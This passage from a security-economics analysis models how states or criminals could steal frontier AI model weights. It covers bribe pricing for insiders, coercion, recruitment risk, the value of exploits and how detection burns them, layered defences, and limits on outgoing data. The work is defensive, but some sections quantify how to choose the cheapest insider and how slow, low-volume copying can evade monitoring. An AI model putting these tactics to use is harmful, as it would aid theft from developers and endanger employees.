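Spies inside government agencies have received sums similar to Williams's but much heavier punishments. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who knew the identities of the agency's Soviet sources, approached the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and received about $2.5 million before his arrest in 1994. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked on counterintelligence, received about $1.4 million in cash, diamonds and bank deposits over two decades. Both got life sentences. The FBI identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer $7 million for the file on him, about five times what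 Hanssen had received.

### Most known spies were unpaid

Million-dollar payments are unusual. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for the US Defense Department research centre PERSEREC, covers 209 Americans. Of the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, 68% received no payment. Money was a motive for 28% and divided loyalties for 22%. About 60% volunteered, and family or friends drew in many of the rest, so foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter.

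The figure for unpaid spies is less surprising given that the authorities stopped a quarter of the 67 before they could pass on anything, and that the database also includes people who leaked to the press or broke export laws. But even if nobody in the intercepted quarter was paid, 57% of those who did pass on information were also unpaid.

These figures cover only spies who were discovered. Herbig accepted that there were undoubtedly others, and they may differ from the known ones. Suppose the authorities catch 60% of volunteers, who often begin clumsily by contacting an embassy, but only 20% of the people a professional service recruits. The 40 or so volunteers in the group would then represent about 67 real ones, and the 16 professional recruits would represent 80. Recruitment by foreign services would be more common than volunteering, even though volunteers outnumber recruits among the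 known cases.

Most of the people in the database also stole government secrets, which are hard to use without a government buyer. A thief who takes AI methods can be rewarded later with a salary or an investment, as Ding hoped to be. That makes it harder to tell who has been paid.

### A price for one employee

A rough price for a bribe comes from what the employee stands to lose. An employee who cares only about money should refuse any offer smaller than this:

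**Minimum bribe = chance of getting caught × (pay and shares lost + cost of prison)**

Suppose a researcher would lose $10 million of future pay and shares if caught, considers a prison term as bad as losing $20 million, and sees a 30% chance of getting caught. The expected loss is 30% of $30 million, so the researcher needs a bribe of about $9 million. If the police would also seize the bribe, the researcher keeps it only 70% of the time and needs about $12.9 million.

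A $9 million bribe would take nearly all of the $10 million budget RAND assumes for an OC4 operation, and it is nine times the budget of an OC3 group. An OC5 operation, with $1 billion, could pay it more than a hundred times.

Very high pay raises the minimum bribe, but by less than the pay itself. If the researcher had $50 million at stake instead of $10 million, the minimum bribe would rise by 30 cents for each extra dollar, to $21 million. Only money the researcher would lose counts, so shares already sold add nothing unless a court could seize the proceeds. Rich people may also care less about another few million dollars, which would raise the minimum bribe further.

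High pay also makes a bribe harder to notice. Ames, on a government salary, paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Williams spent about $1.3 million on holidays, cars, jewellery and a deposit on a house, but had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period. Expensive purchases would attract even less attention at a company where many staff are millionaires.

The attacker will look for the cheapest person with access. A data-centre technician with $500,000 at stake, who sees prison as a $5 million loss and puts the chance of getting caught at 20%, would need a payment of only $1.1 million, which is 20% of the combined $5.5 million loss. Raising researchers' pay doesn't protect the weights if the technician can copy them too.

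The employee's guess about the risk matters more than the real risk. If the researcher thinks the chance of getting caught is 5% instead of 30%, their price falls from $9 million to $1.5 million. Williams had some reason to be confident, because he could see the logs. Someone with as much to lose as the researcher would have accepted his $4 million only if they thought the chance of getting caught was below about 13%.

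Light sentences also lower the minimum bribe. If researchers expect a sentence like Ding's and regard it as a $3 million loss, the minimum falls to $3.9 million. The ruling in that case may also encourage a state to recruit through a private company. An insider who does not know that a government is behind the offer is harder to convict of economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years per count, compared with ten for trade-secret theft. Williams's lawyer similarly argued that prosecutors had no evidence that his client knew the tools would go to the Russian government.

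### Debt, threats and loyalty

The formula assumes that the employee weighs only sums of money and has time to think. Someone who owes $200,000 to a violent lender may accept a bribe of that amount at once, because refusing could be worse than a 30% chance of prison. Debt can also weaken the deterrent, since an employee close to bankruptcy may already expect to lose the house and career that would otherwise make taking a bribe too risky.

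Threats can remove the need for a bribe. If an employee values a parent's safety at $30 million and believes a threat to harm the parent, refusing is far worse for the employee than the $9 million expected loss from stealing. The attacker still has to pay to find the relative and make the threat believable, which may be cheap for the state where the relative lives. But coerced employees have a reason to want the police to intervene, and may report the threat if they think the company can protect their family.

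Loyalty can raise or lower the price of recruiting an insider. Some people would not betray their colleagues for any amount. Others would steal for free, because they think a dangerous technology should be public or because they want their own country to have it. A state that finds such a person saves the bribe but cannot easily use money to find another.

An agent whom a state places in the company needs no bribe, and the developer pays the agent's salary. The state mostly spends time, because it has to train or find someone good enough to be hired and then wait until the agent gets access to something valuable. RAND's experts thought this was probably beyond criminals but feasible for OC4 and OC5 operations. The wait matters less to a state that wants lasting access to the newest models.

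### The recruiter's risk

Any employee who receives an offer might report it. If 5% of employees would do so, and each decides independently, an attacker who approaches ten employees has a 40% chance of being reported at least once (1 − 0.95^10). Approaching 20 raises that chance to 64%.

A state can lose an intelligence officer when a recruitment attempt is exposed. Xu Yanjun, who worked for China's Ministry of State Security, cultivated engineers at aviation companies, often by inviting them to give talks in China. One, at GE Aviation, received $3,500 for a presentation in 2017. After the FBI discovered the contact, the engineer helped lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. Belgium extradited him to the United States, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States released him in a prisoner exchange in November 2024, after China had been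 without his work for more than six years.

Recruiters can avoid much of this danger by staying in their own country. Operation Zero dealt with Williams online from Russia, and he had contacted it first. An approach can also look like an ordinary job offer, which few employees would think to report. A recruiter in China contacted Ding on WeChat and put him in touch with six companies before the Beijing start-up showed interest. Nothing in the reported evidence ties that recruiter to the state, and offering an engineer a job is legal. But an intelligence service could begin the same way and ask for documents only after the engineer had accepted the job.

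### What a developer can do to the price

Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before anyone does something sensitive, such as copying model weights. If an attacker had to bribe both people at $9 million each, the total would be $18 million. Each would also worry that the other might confess. If that worry raised their perceived chance of getting caught from 30% to 45%, the attacker would have to pay $27 million in total.

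For a state with plenty of money, the extra approaches may matter more than the extra bribes. Suppose 2% of employees would accept an offer, 5% would report it, and the rest would refuse and say nothing. If the recruiter keeps asking until somebody accepts or reports, the chance of getting a recruit before a report is 2 in 7, or 29%. If the recruiter needs two recruits, the chance of getting both before a report is 29% of 29%, or about 8%. Making reporting easier has a similar effect, as the table shows.

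| Chance of success before anyone reports | 5% would report | 20% would report |
|---|---|---|
| One recruit needed | 29% | 9% |
| Two recruits needed | 8% | 0.8% |

These figures assume that the recruiter approaches people at random, but a first recruit who knows the team can pick a more promising second candidate. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who spied for Moscow for nearly two decades, recruited his brother, his son and a friend.

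The second person may also approve without checking. Ding's intern told the court that she did not know he was raising money in China, and that swiping badges for colleagues was common after Google told staff to return to the office. If staff start approving requests to copy weights as a similar favour, the attacker has to bribe only one person. The rule also has to cover administrators. Williams had nearly complete access to Trenchant's secure network, so a rule he could switch off would not have stopped him, but requiring someone else to approve every transfer to a portable device might have.

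Giving fewer people access removes many of the cheapest targets and limits how many people a recruiter can usefully approach. If each employee is 98% likely to stay honest, as Nevo assumes, cutting access from 50 people to ten lowers the chance of at least one leak from 64% to 18%. But a small group is easier to identify and study, so each member may need more protection.

Easy reporting works best when employees can admit to a problem without losing their jobs. An employee being blackmailed over a debt or an affair is more likely to go to the security team if the team will help, and the blackmailer then loses their leverage. Reporting also raises the price of a bribe by making employees think that a colleague will notice something odd. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, the bribe the researcher would require rises from $9 million to $15 million.

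Information from outside their companies exposed both Williams and Ding. Google's systems recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. Its security staff had already questioned Ding about 66 files, but they found the hundreds of others only after the outside tip.

### The effect on research and on foreign-born staff

The main objection to these measures is that they slow research. Staff who study how a model works often need direct access to its weights, and waiting for approval interrupts them. Reviewing the requests need not take much staff time. A thousand requests a week, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours, roughly the work of two people. Researchers could lose far more time waiting, particularly at night or when the only person who can approve requests is away. A developer can limit these delays by letting researchers run experiments on the weights freely and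 requiring approval only for copying the weights out.

Concern about insiders can also turn into suspicion of everyone born abroad. There is some evidence of a higher risk: the Federation of American Scientists (2008) reported an earlier PERSEREC study which found that spies since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalized citizens and to have foreign ties. But 65% of the spies since 1990 were still native-born. Suppose 500 of a developer's 1,000 employees were born abroad, and 1 in 200 of them would steal, five times the rate among the others. Treating all 500 as suspects would mean suspecting about 497 honest people to find two or three thieves.

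Companies that suspect people based on nationality can also miss the thief. Williams was an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, a background that would have reassured most American employers. Meanwhile, Trenchant had fired a developer who denied taking anything and said he had no access to the kind of exploit the company suspected him of stealing.

Rights groups criticised the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which brought a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. A developer that treated its own staff of Chinese origin as suspects could make them easier to recruit. Herbig found that, after money and divided loyalties, disgruntlement was among the most common motives for spying, and an engineer whom the company already distrusts has less to lose by leaving with its files.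 Employees with relatives in China are also among those a Chinese intelligence officer is most likely to threaten, and they will be slower to report a threat if they expect to become suspects themselves.

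## What does an attacker lose when its access is discovered?

An attacker that gets in with an exploit, a stolen password or a bribed employee can lose that way in if the victim notices, which security specialists call burning it. A state may hesitate to burn an exploit even if it paid for it years ago, so a developer that is good at noticing intruders can make an attack more expensive without making the break-in any harder.

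An attacker whose exploit is discovered can lose much more than the price of a new one. When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it releases a fix, and the exploit stops working against every target that installs the fix. Investigators can also search other networks for the same malicious files and servers, which may expose the attacker's other operations. Ellis adds that a discovery can help identify the attacker, teach its techniques to others and cause diplomatic trouble.

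### Operation Triangulation

In early 2023, Kaspersky noticed strange network traffic from iPhones at its Moscow headquarters. The phones had received invisible messages whose attachments launched a chain of exploits and installed spyware without the owner tapping anything. The oldest traces of the campaign dated from 2019.

Before installing the spyware, the attackers ran two small programs that gathered information about the phone and helped them avoid infecting security researchers. Kaspersky concluded that these checks were meant to keep the exploits from being exposed. The second program also deleted crash reports and traces of the message. To find those traces, it carried a disguised list of 40 Apple accounts that the attackers used, and Kaspersky recovered most of them. The attackers could not erase evidence from Kaspersky's record of its own Wi-Fi traffic.

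Kaspersky's researchers kept their discovery secret. They assumed the attackers could listen through the phones, so they met in person and put their phones in airplane mode or in bags that block radio signals. They then waited for the attackers to infect the phones again, and tampered with the traffic to capture each stage of the attack. After several months they had the spyware and its add-on modules, and four zero-days to report to Apple.

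Kaspersky announced the discovery of the iPhone spyware in June 2023, publishing the addresses of the attackers' servers and a free tool for checking phones. Russia's security service said the same day that it had found several thousand infected iPhones, apparently part of the same campaign. By late July Apple had fixed all four flaws. The spyware disappeared whenever a phone restarted, so the fixes also stopped the attackers from reinfecting phones. The exploits alone would have been expensive to replace, since brokers were offering millions of dollars for a full chain of iPhone exploits.

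The people who wrote the exploits recovered, however. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that came to light in 2025. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) found that one part of the kit was an updated version of a Triangulation exploit, and that its developers had written two others after the campaign became public. The code checks for an iOS version released in December 2023, so they were probably producing new exploits within about six months of the campaign becoming public. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author wrote the old and new exploits, but nobody has shown that this author still worked for the same spies.

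Exploits can also keep some of their value after they are discovered. Google first saw an iPhone exploit kit used by a surveillance company's customer, then by suspected Russian spies targeting Ukrainians, and finally by criminals in China stealing cryptocurrency. By then Apple had fixed the flaws, but many people had not updated their phones. Google suspects there is a market for second-hand zero-days, which would let an attacker recover part of its loss.

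### When is an exploit worth risking?

The NSA has automated part of the decision about which exploit to risk on a target. *The NSA's New Risk Analysis* (Schneier, 2013) describes FOXACID, a set of servers that attack the computers of people the agency has tricked into visiting them. The servers choose an exploit by weighing the expected value of the target's data against the risks of the attack. They might use a rare zero-day on a valuable target, but they might hold it back if the target is technically sophisticated and could discover it. Both considerations apply to a frontier AI developer, which is a valuable and sophisticated target.

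*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this trade-off mathematically. Each year the attacker sees how much it could gain by using an exploit (or any other secret means of access) and decides whether to use it. It doesn't know what future years will offer, only how likely each possible gain is. The victim may discover the exploit if the attacker uses it, and somebody may fix the flaw even if the attacker waits. The attacker's best policy is to use the exploit whenever the gain reaches a certain threshold.

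In the example, the gain each year is random, from 1 to 6, like the roll of a die. The last column shows the values for an attacker that waits for a gain of 3 or more.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Stakes: what the attacker could gain this year | 1 to 6, all equally likely |
| T | Threshold: the lowest stakes at which the attacker uses the exploit | 3 |
| Pr(s ≥ T) | Chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold | 4/6 |
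| G(T) | Average gain in the years when the attacker uses it | (3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/4 = 4.5 |
| w | Value today of a gain of 1 next year | 0.9 |
| S | Stealth: chance that the exploit still works next year if used | 0.4 |
| P | Persistence: chance that it still works next year if not used | 0.8 |
| V | Value of the exploit to its owner, including future uses | To be calculated |

If the attacker uses the exploit this year, it gains G(T) on average and has a chance S of still owning something worth V next year. If it waits, it gains nothing now and has a chance P of still owning it. Weighting the two cases by how often they happen gives

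V = Pr(s ≥ T)·(G(T) + w·S·V) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))·w·P·V

Collecting the terms that contain V on the left and dividing gives

**V = Pr(s ≥ T)·G(T) / [(1 − w·P) + Pr(s ≥ T)·w·(P − S)]**

For a threshold of 3, the top line is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The bottom line is (1 − 0.72) + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.52, so V is 3/0.52, or 5.77. The other thresholds are all worse:

| Use the exploit at stakes of at least | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
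|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the exploit | 5.47 | 5.75 | 5.77 | 5.43 | 4.58 | 2.94 |

In the model, waiting leaves the attacker with a future value of w·P·V, while using the exploit once leaves w·S·V, so the attacker loses w·(P − S)·V with each use. Here that is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1. A gain of 2 is slightly too small to justify using the exploit, but a gain of 3 is enough.

A defender can lower S by detecting attacks more often, and P by finding and fixing flaws faster. Both reduce the value of the exploit, but they have opposite effects on how willing the attacker is to wait before using it. The table uses Axelrod and Iliev's values and adds the average number of times the attacker uses the exploit before losing it.

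| Situation | P | S | Best threshold | Value | Average uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor detection | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 9.46 | 3.3 |
| The example above | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 | 1.4 |
| Very good detection | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 | 1.0 |
| Faster fixes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 4.27 | 1.25 |

Improving detection from poor to moderate makes the attacker skip the least valuable targets and more than halves the number of attacks. Faster fixes make the exploit less valuable, but they also encourage the attacker to use it immediately, even for a gain of 1. This matches d'Antoine's account of half-days, the zero-days that AI is likely to expose soon. Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more searching for flaws would lead attackers to use exploits earlier.

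Governments do not always follow such a policy. Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to China's decision in 2010 to stop exporting rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan and other countries then invested in production outside China, so China could not use the threat as effectively again. Axelrod and Iliev thought China should have saved the threat for a more important dispute. A state that misjudges its exploits in the same way might attack a developer when, according to the model, it should wait.

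### A single, very valuable prize

Most years bring small opportunities, and a few bring very large ones. Suppose the six possible gains are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, with everything else as in the example. The attacker then does best by waiting for a gain of at least 8, and it loses about 7.3 with each use. Detection now protects the three least valuable targets instead of two, but it doesn't protect the target worth 32, which the attacker has been saving the exploit for.

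For a state that wants the best AI models, stealing the weights may be worth losing an exploit. Suppose the exploit would earn the state $20 million elsewhere and there is a 50% chance of losing it during the theft, for an expected loss of $10 million. If an unreleased model is worth $500 million more to the state than any substitute, and the attack has a 40% chance of success, the expected gain is $200 million. Even if the state were certain to lose the exploit, the loss would be a tenth of the expected gain.

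A less valuable model may not be worth stealing. In the earlier example of a public model that open models were about to match, a copy taken 60 days after release was worth $33 million, so a 40% chance of getting it is worth about $13 million. Risking the exploit costs $10 million, and an OC4 operation could cost up to another $10 million, so the theft would probably lose money.

AI also weakens the threat of burning by making some exploits much cheaper to replace, which would reduce the $10 million loss.

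### What the threat of discovery can deter

The risk of burning an exploit matters much more in routine spying. Reading a developer's email might give a state information worth $5 million, which does not justify a $10 million risk. The state would be more likely to try a fake login page or a published flaw, which the developer has a better chance of stopping.

Detection can also end repeated theft. A state with lasting access to a developer's network can copy each new model as it appears. Suppose each copy is worth $100 million and has a 20% chance of exposing the intruder. On average, the state gets five copies, worth $500 million. If better monitoring raises the chance to 50%, the state gets two, worth $200 million. The monitoring reduces the state's expected gain by $300 million, 15 times the value of the exploit, although it doesn't prevent the first theft.

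An intruder that would lose its access if discovered has a reason to leave some models alone. Suppose it could steal a model worth $30 million today, with a 50% chance of exposure, or wait a few months for one worth $100 million. Stealing the first would halve its chance of getting the second, an expected loss of $50 million, so it does better to wait as long as it expects its access to last.

Sharing tools between operations raises the cost of discovery further. If the state used the same malicious software in 40 other operations worth $10 million each, exposing it could cost another $400 million. At a 50% chance of discovery, the total expected loss would be $210 million, slightly more than the $200 million the state expected from the unreleased model. An OC5 operation could afford to avoid this by building separate tools for attacking the developer. The threat of discovery would then add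 the price of those tools to the cost of the theft.

A leak can do an attacker the same damage as the discovery of its access. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published secret hacking tools that almost certainly belonged to the NSA. According to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016), the collection contained 15 exploits, several of which appeared to use zero-days in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Once those companies knew about the flaws, they could fix them for all their customers.

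### Slow detection and silent victims

These deterrents depend on somebody noticing the intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers breaches investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google business. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days overall, but 122 days in espionage cases. Some intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days.

A spy who entered Anthropic's network at the start of August 2026 and stayed for the median of 122 days would have been there until the end of November, long enough to see all three of the internal models on Kaplan's charts. If investigators found spies at a steady rate with that median, about 13% would last a year. The true share must be higher, because the figures leave out intruders nobody has found. In *If the NSA has been hacking everything* (2015), Thinkst asked why no defender seemed to have caught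 the agency when the Snowden documents showed it had broken into so many important targets.

A victim can also discover an intruder without discovering the exploit. Kutscher notes that companies commonly keep network records for only 90 days, so an intruder who has been there for 122 days broke in before the records begin. The company can remove the intruder but may never find the flaw, in which case the attacker can return using the same exploit. If companies kept records for two years, attackers would be more likely to lose their exploits when discovered, and storage is cheap compared with most other defences. This would only partly solve the problem, because the routers and remote-access gateways that spies favour often store little evidence of their own.

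An attacker loses less if the company that discovers its access tells nobody about the software flaw it exploited. The company can protect itself, but the attacker can go on using the exploit against everyone else. If 90% of the exploit's $20 million value came from other targets, the attacker would lose only $2 million. Companies may stay silent because they fear losing customers or attracting lawsuits. The attacker loses much more if the company reports the flaw to the software's maker, which it can do without announcing the breach.

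### Attackers who accept being seen

Some attackers want the victim to know. In 2012 Iran attacked the Saudi oil company Aramco and reached 30,000 of its workstations. Aramco noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev think Iran was in a hurry to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive after Stuxnet, the cyberattack on its nuclear programme. A thief who wants AI weights has less reason to reveal the attack, because discovery could lead the developer to tighten its security or release a better model sooner.

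Other attackers care little if the victim finds out. By 2013 investigators had often caught the Chinese military spying on American companies, but the spying continued because many targets had weak defences or had not installed fixes for known flaws. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the attackers may have expected their tools to stop working soon anyway, or expected some victims to take years to notice. An attacker who uses a stolen password or a known vulnerability does not lose a valuable exploit when discovered. A developer therefore has to close these easy ways in, so that attackers must rely on zero-days or recruited insiders, which they could lose if discovered.

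### Sharing the evidence

In the Mandiant investigations, victims found the first evidence of an intruder in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. In the rest, the first sign came from outside, so a developer depends partly on what other organisations find and are willing to share.

Schechter and Smith argued that a company known for sharing evidence is a less attractive target, because robbing it makes the thief's later robberies harder. A warning about a suspicious pattern of traffic may be enough for the next victim to stop the attack.

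Suppose a state uses the same tool to keep access to four AI developers, and each developer has a 20% chance of discovering it in a given year. If the developers keep their discoveries to themselves, the state still has access to an average of 3.2 of them at the end of the year. If they warn each other, one discovery can close all four. The chance that at least one developer discovers the tool is 59% (1 − 0.8^4), so the average falls to 1.6. The state could protect itself by using a different tool for each developer, but it would have to pay for four tools.

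The Coruna kit shows how shared evidence can help investigators learn more about an attacker's tools. Google's report listed web addresses that were spreading the kit, and some were still active when Kaspersky's researchers read it. They downloaded every component and recognised code from the attack on their own phones three years earlier. Google had also learned the names the kit's developers had given each exploit, because the criminals had mistakenly put a test version online. A state that passes its exploits to less careful groups risks this kind of exposure with each one.

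Developers also have to decide when to share what they discover about an attack. If Kaspersky had announced its discovery in the first week, the attackers could have withdrawn before the company captured the zero-days, and Apple might not have known what to fix. But while Kaspersky collected evidence, other victims' phones remained infected. A private warning to a few people at each developer would reduce this problem, provided that none of them betrays their employer as Peter Williams did.

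Sharing details of an intrusion helps least when the attacker relied on exploits, servers and accounts that it used against only one developer, because other companies have no trace of them. A state that wanted one company's unreleased model would have good reason to work this way.

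## Do layers of defence add up?

A thief who gets into a developer's network still has to reach the weights and get them out. Each obstacle on the way makes the theft slower, more expensive or more likely to fail, unless the thief can go around it.

### Several layers on one route

Suppose a thief has to get past three layers of defence, each of which stops 70% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A thief who needs a separate $500,000 exploit for each layer also has to spend $1.5 million, and could lose all three exploits if the developer notices the attack.

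But if one administrator account can switch off all three layers, and the thief has a 30% chance of stealing that account, the chance of success goes back to 30%.

RAND calls a layer independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. SL3 requires two independent layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because stronger attackers have more zero-days. The table shows how much the extra layers help if each stops 70% of attempts, first with no shared weakness and then with a 1% chance that something opens all of them at once. Both percentages are illustrative.

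| Independent layers | Thief's chance with no shared weakness | Thief's chance with a 1% shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 9% | 9.9% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.007% | 1.0% |

Going from four layers to eight makes the thief's chance of success more than 100 times smaller if the layers share no weakness, but reduces it by less than half if they share one. A developer with four good layers may therefore gain more from looking for what they have in common, such as an administrator, a software update system or a supplier, than from adding another four.

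The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires every network link between buildings to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic. This follows an NSA practice called the Rule of Two. The second device would not help if both used the same cipher and that cipher was weak, which is a more realistic worry now that Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Using different products also makes a system more complicated, and so easier to set up wrongly.

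### The cheapest route

Suppose stealing the weights would cost $5 million through software flaws, $2 million through an insider and $1 million through a supplier. The thief uses the supplier. If the developer doubles the cost of the software route to $10 million, the theft still costs $1 million. If it instead raises the cost of the supplier route to $4 million, the theft costs $2 million, because the thief turns to the insider.

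RAND warned developers that spending more on keeping hackers out does not make up for poor physical security or an employee who takes bribes. It also warned that excellent security on one system does not protect the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

The cheapest route depends on the thief. A criminal gang may have no way to tamper with a supplier's equipment, while a state with an agent already working at the supplier might pay much less than $1 million. Better software security can therefore stop one attacker and make no difference to another. The cheapest route also depends on the odds of success. If a $1 million attempt through the supplier works one time in ten, it costs an average of $10 million per successful theft, so a $2 million insider who succeeds half the time is cheaper, at $4 million.

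Some defences affect every route, because the weights have to leave the developer's premises whether the thief starts with a software flaw, a bribe or a tampered server. A measure that makes this step $3 million more expensive raises the cost of the three routes to $8 million, $5 million and $4 million, so the cheapest theft costs $3 million more.

### Waiting to see what attackers use

A developer rarely knows which route is cheapest for an attacker. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, 2009) models this problem. The attacker repeatedly uses the cheapest route still open, as long as the attack is profitable. The defender has only a rough idea of how the routes rank, and can pay to close some in advance or wait and close each one after an attack reveals it. In the model, a defender who is unsure enough may do best by starting with few defences and closing the routes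 attackers use. The best balance also depends on how much earlier spending the defender has to write off when it upgrades.

In a simplified example, a company has ten possible weak points, each costing $1 million to fix. Attackers will find only two of them cheap enough to exploit, but the company doesn't know which two. Fixing all ten costs $10 million. If the company waits, it suffers two thefts and then makes two repairs, which costs $4 million in total if each theft costs $1 million. Waiting costs more than fixing everything only if each theft costs more than $4 million.

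This reasoning fails for model weights. If losing them would cost $1 billion, the company should spend the $10 million in advance. It may not learn that a theft took place, and if it does, it can fix the weak point to protect its next model but cannot get the stolen one back.

A developer can still find its weak points by hiring people to attack it. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, and with employee credentials for testing what an insider could do. At SL4, software inside the protected system constantly tries to contact the internet, to check that it can't. If such tests cost $2 million and find the two attractive weak points, the developer spends $4 million in total, as it would by waiting, but suffers no thefts. But hired testers cannot do everything a state can, such as threatening an employee's parents or intercepting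 equipment on its way to the developer.

### What each measure demands of an attacker

Few public prices exist for getting past the defences experts recommend for model weights. The table shows the easy method each defence removes and what an attacker needs instead.

| Measure | What no longer works | What the attacker needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage | Finding a forgotten copy on a laptop or test server | A way into the systems the developer watches most closely |
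| Narrow interfaces | Copying the file with a stolen staff account | A flaw in a small amount of carefully reviewed code |
| Confidential computing | Taking over a server and reading the weights from its memory | A flaw in the chip or its approved code, or a physical attack |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Opening a machine and connecting to its parts | Specialist equipment and time alone with the machine |
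| Vetting | Planting or recruiting someone with obvious warning signs | A more convincing candidate and more time |
| Isolation from outside networks | Controlling the theft over the internet | A person inside, or equipment tampered with before delivery |

Central storage gets rid of stray copies. In the conference talk *Security* (May 2025), Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers. At SL3, employees cannot make extra copies, and setting up an authorised copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

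Narrow interfaces let staff use the weights without being able to read them. A researcher might send inputs to a model and get back only its final results. These interfaces are harder to design than they seem. RAND pointed out that even a function that returns a single weight would let a thief collect them all by running it repeatedly.

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it would be a major improvement, but it was not ready for large-scale use in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and chip makers don't promise that the protection will withstand a physical attack. A thief might also combine several approved operations in a way that leaks the weights.

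The strongest hardware defence in RAND's plan would be a sealed device that could run and fine-tune a model but could not output its weights. Companies already use similar devices to protect the cryptographic keys for secure websites. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI models.

Vetting works best on people with a visible problem. A US Defense Department study cited by RAND found that in almost 40% of cases in which employees were convicted of stealing data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. In the rest, nobody reported noticing anything. Vetting also cannot predict whether a state will later threaten an honest employee's family.

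Isolation forces an attacker to get something or someone into the facility, but it is not a complete defence. Brundage notes that Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's closely guarded enrichment plant at Natanz using the Stuxnet malware, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars, the whole budget of an OC5 operation. A thief would also have to get terabytes of data back out, whereas Stuxnet only had to get in and do damage.

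### Limits on outgoing data

Developers can also restrict how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, which would slow down any theft over the network, whoever is behind it. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, copying it takes at least 200 days. During that time the thief has to avoid detection. If the chance of detection is p each day and the theft takes T days, then

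**chance of finishing undetected = (1 − p)^T**

With a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 200 days has a 0.99^200, or about 13%, chance of finishing undetected. Halving the limit doubles the time to 400 days and reduces that chance to about 2%.

The result depends heavily on monitoring. If the daily chance of detection were 0.1%, a 200-day theft would succeed 82% of the time. A patient thief could also take less than the daily limit. If taking 5 gigabytes a day instead of 10 cut the daily risk from 1% to 0.2%, the theft would last 400 days but succeed 45% of the time.

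Slowing a theft makes it less valuable to the thief, even if nobody detects it. In the earlier example, a stolen model was worth $1 million a day until open models caught up 93 days after its release. A thief who started copying it on the day of release would gain $43 million if copying took 50 days, but nothing if it took 200. An unreleased model stays valuable for longer, so the thief has more time.

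In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing data, among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying the model's weights. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out in time. Setting the limits also forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why. The announcement gave no figures, and Anthropic leaves details of its protections out of the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid helping attackers.

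Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered these limits an extremely useful way to prevent theft without much effect on legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive.

Limits on outgoing data work best for unreleased models. Suppose a public model writes a trillion tokens a day. At about four bytes each, that is 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the weights in the example, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would make the service impossible. The same limit would allow 2,500 researchers to receive a million tokens each per day from an internal model.

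Compressing the model's answers would allow tighter limits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) found that asking a model for a shorter version of its answer and then compressing it reduced the text to about 3% of its original size. At that rate, the public model's 4 terabytes would become about 120 gigabytes, still well above the limit.

They also had a small model write its own answer, ask a larger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revise it. Each reply takes a single bit, so the replies for a trillion tokens' worth of 500-token answers would total only 2.5 gigabytes. Among questions that the larger model could answer, this corrected 23% to 72% of the small model's mistakes on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of the gain also appeared when the small model answered its own questions, so only part of the improvement came from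 the larger model's replies.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, which can easily hold 2 terabytes. So SL4 also bans phones and other devices near the weights and requires staff to remove or block USB ports.

### When the weights are smaller than they look

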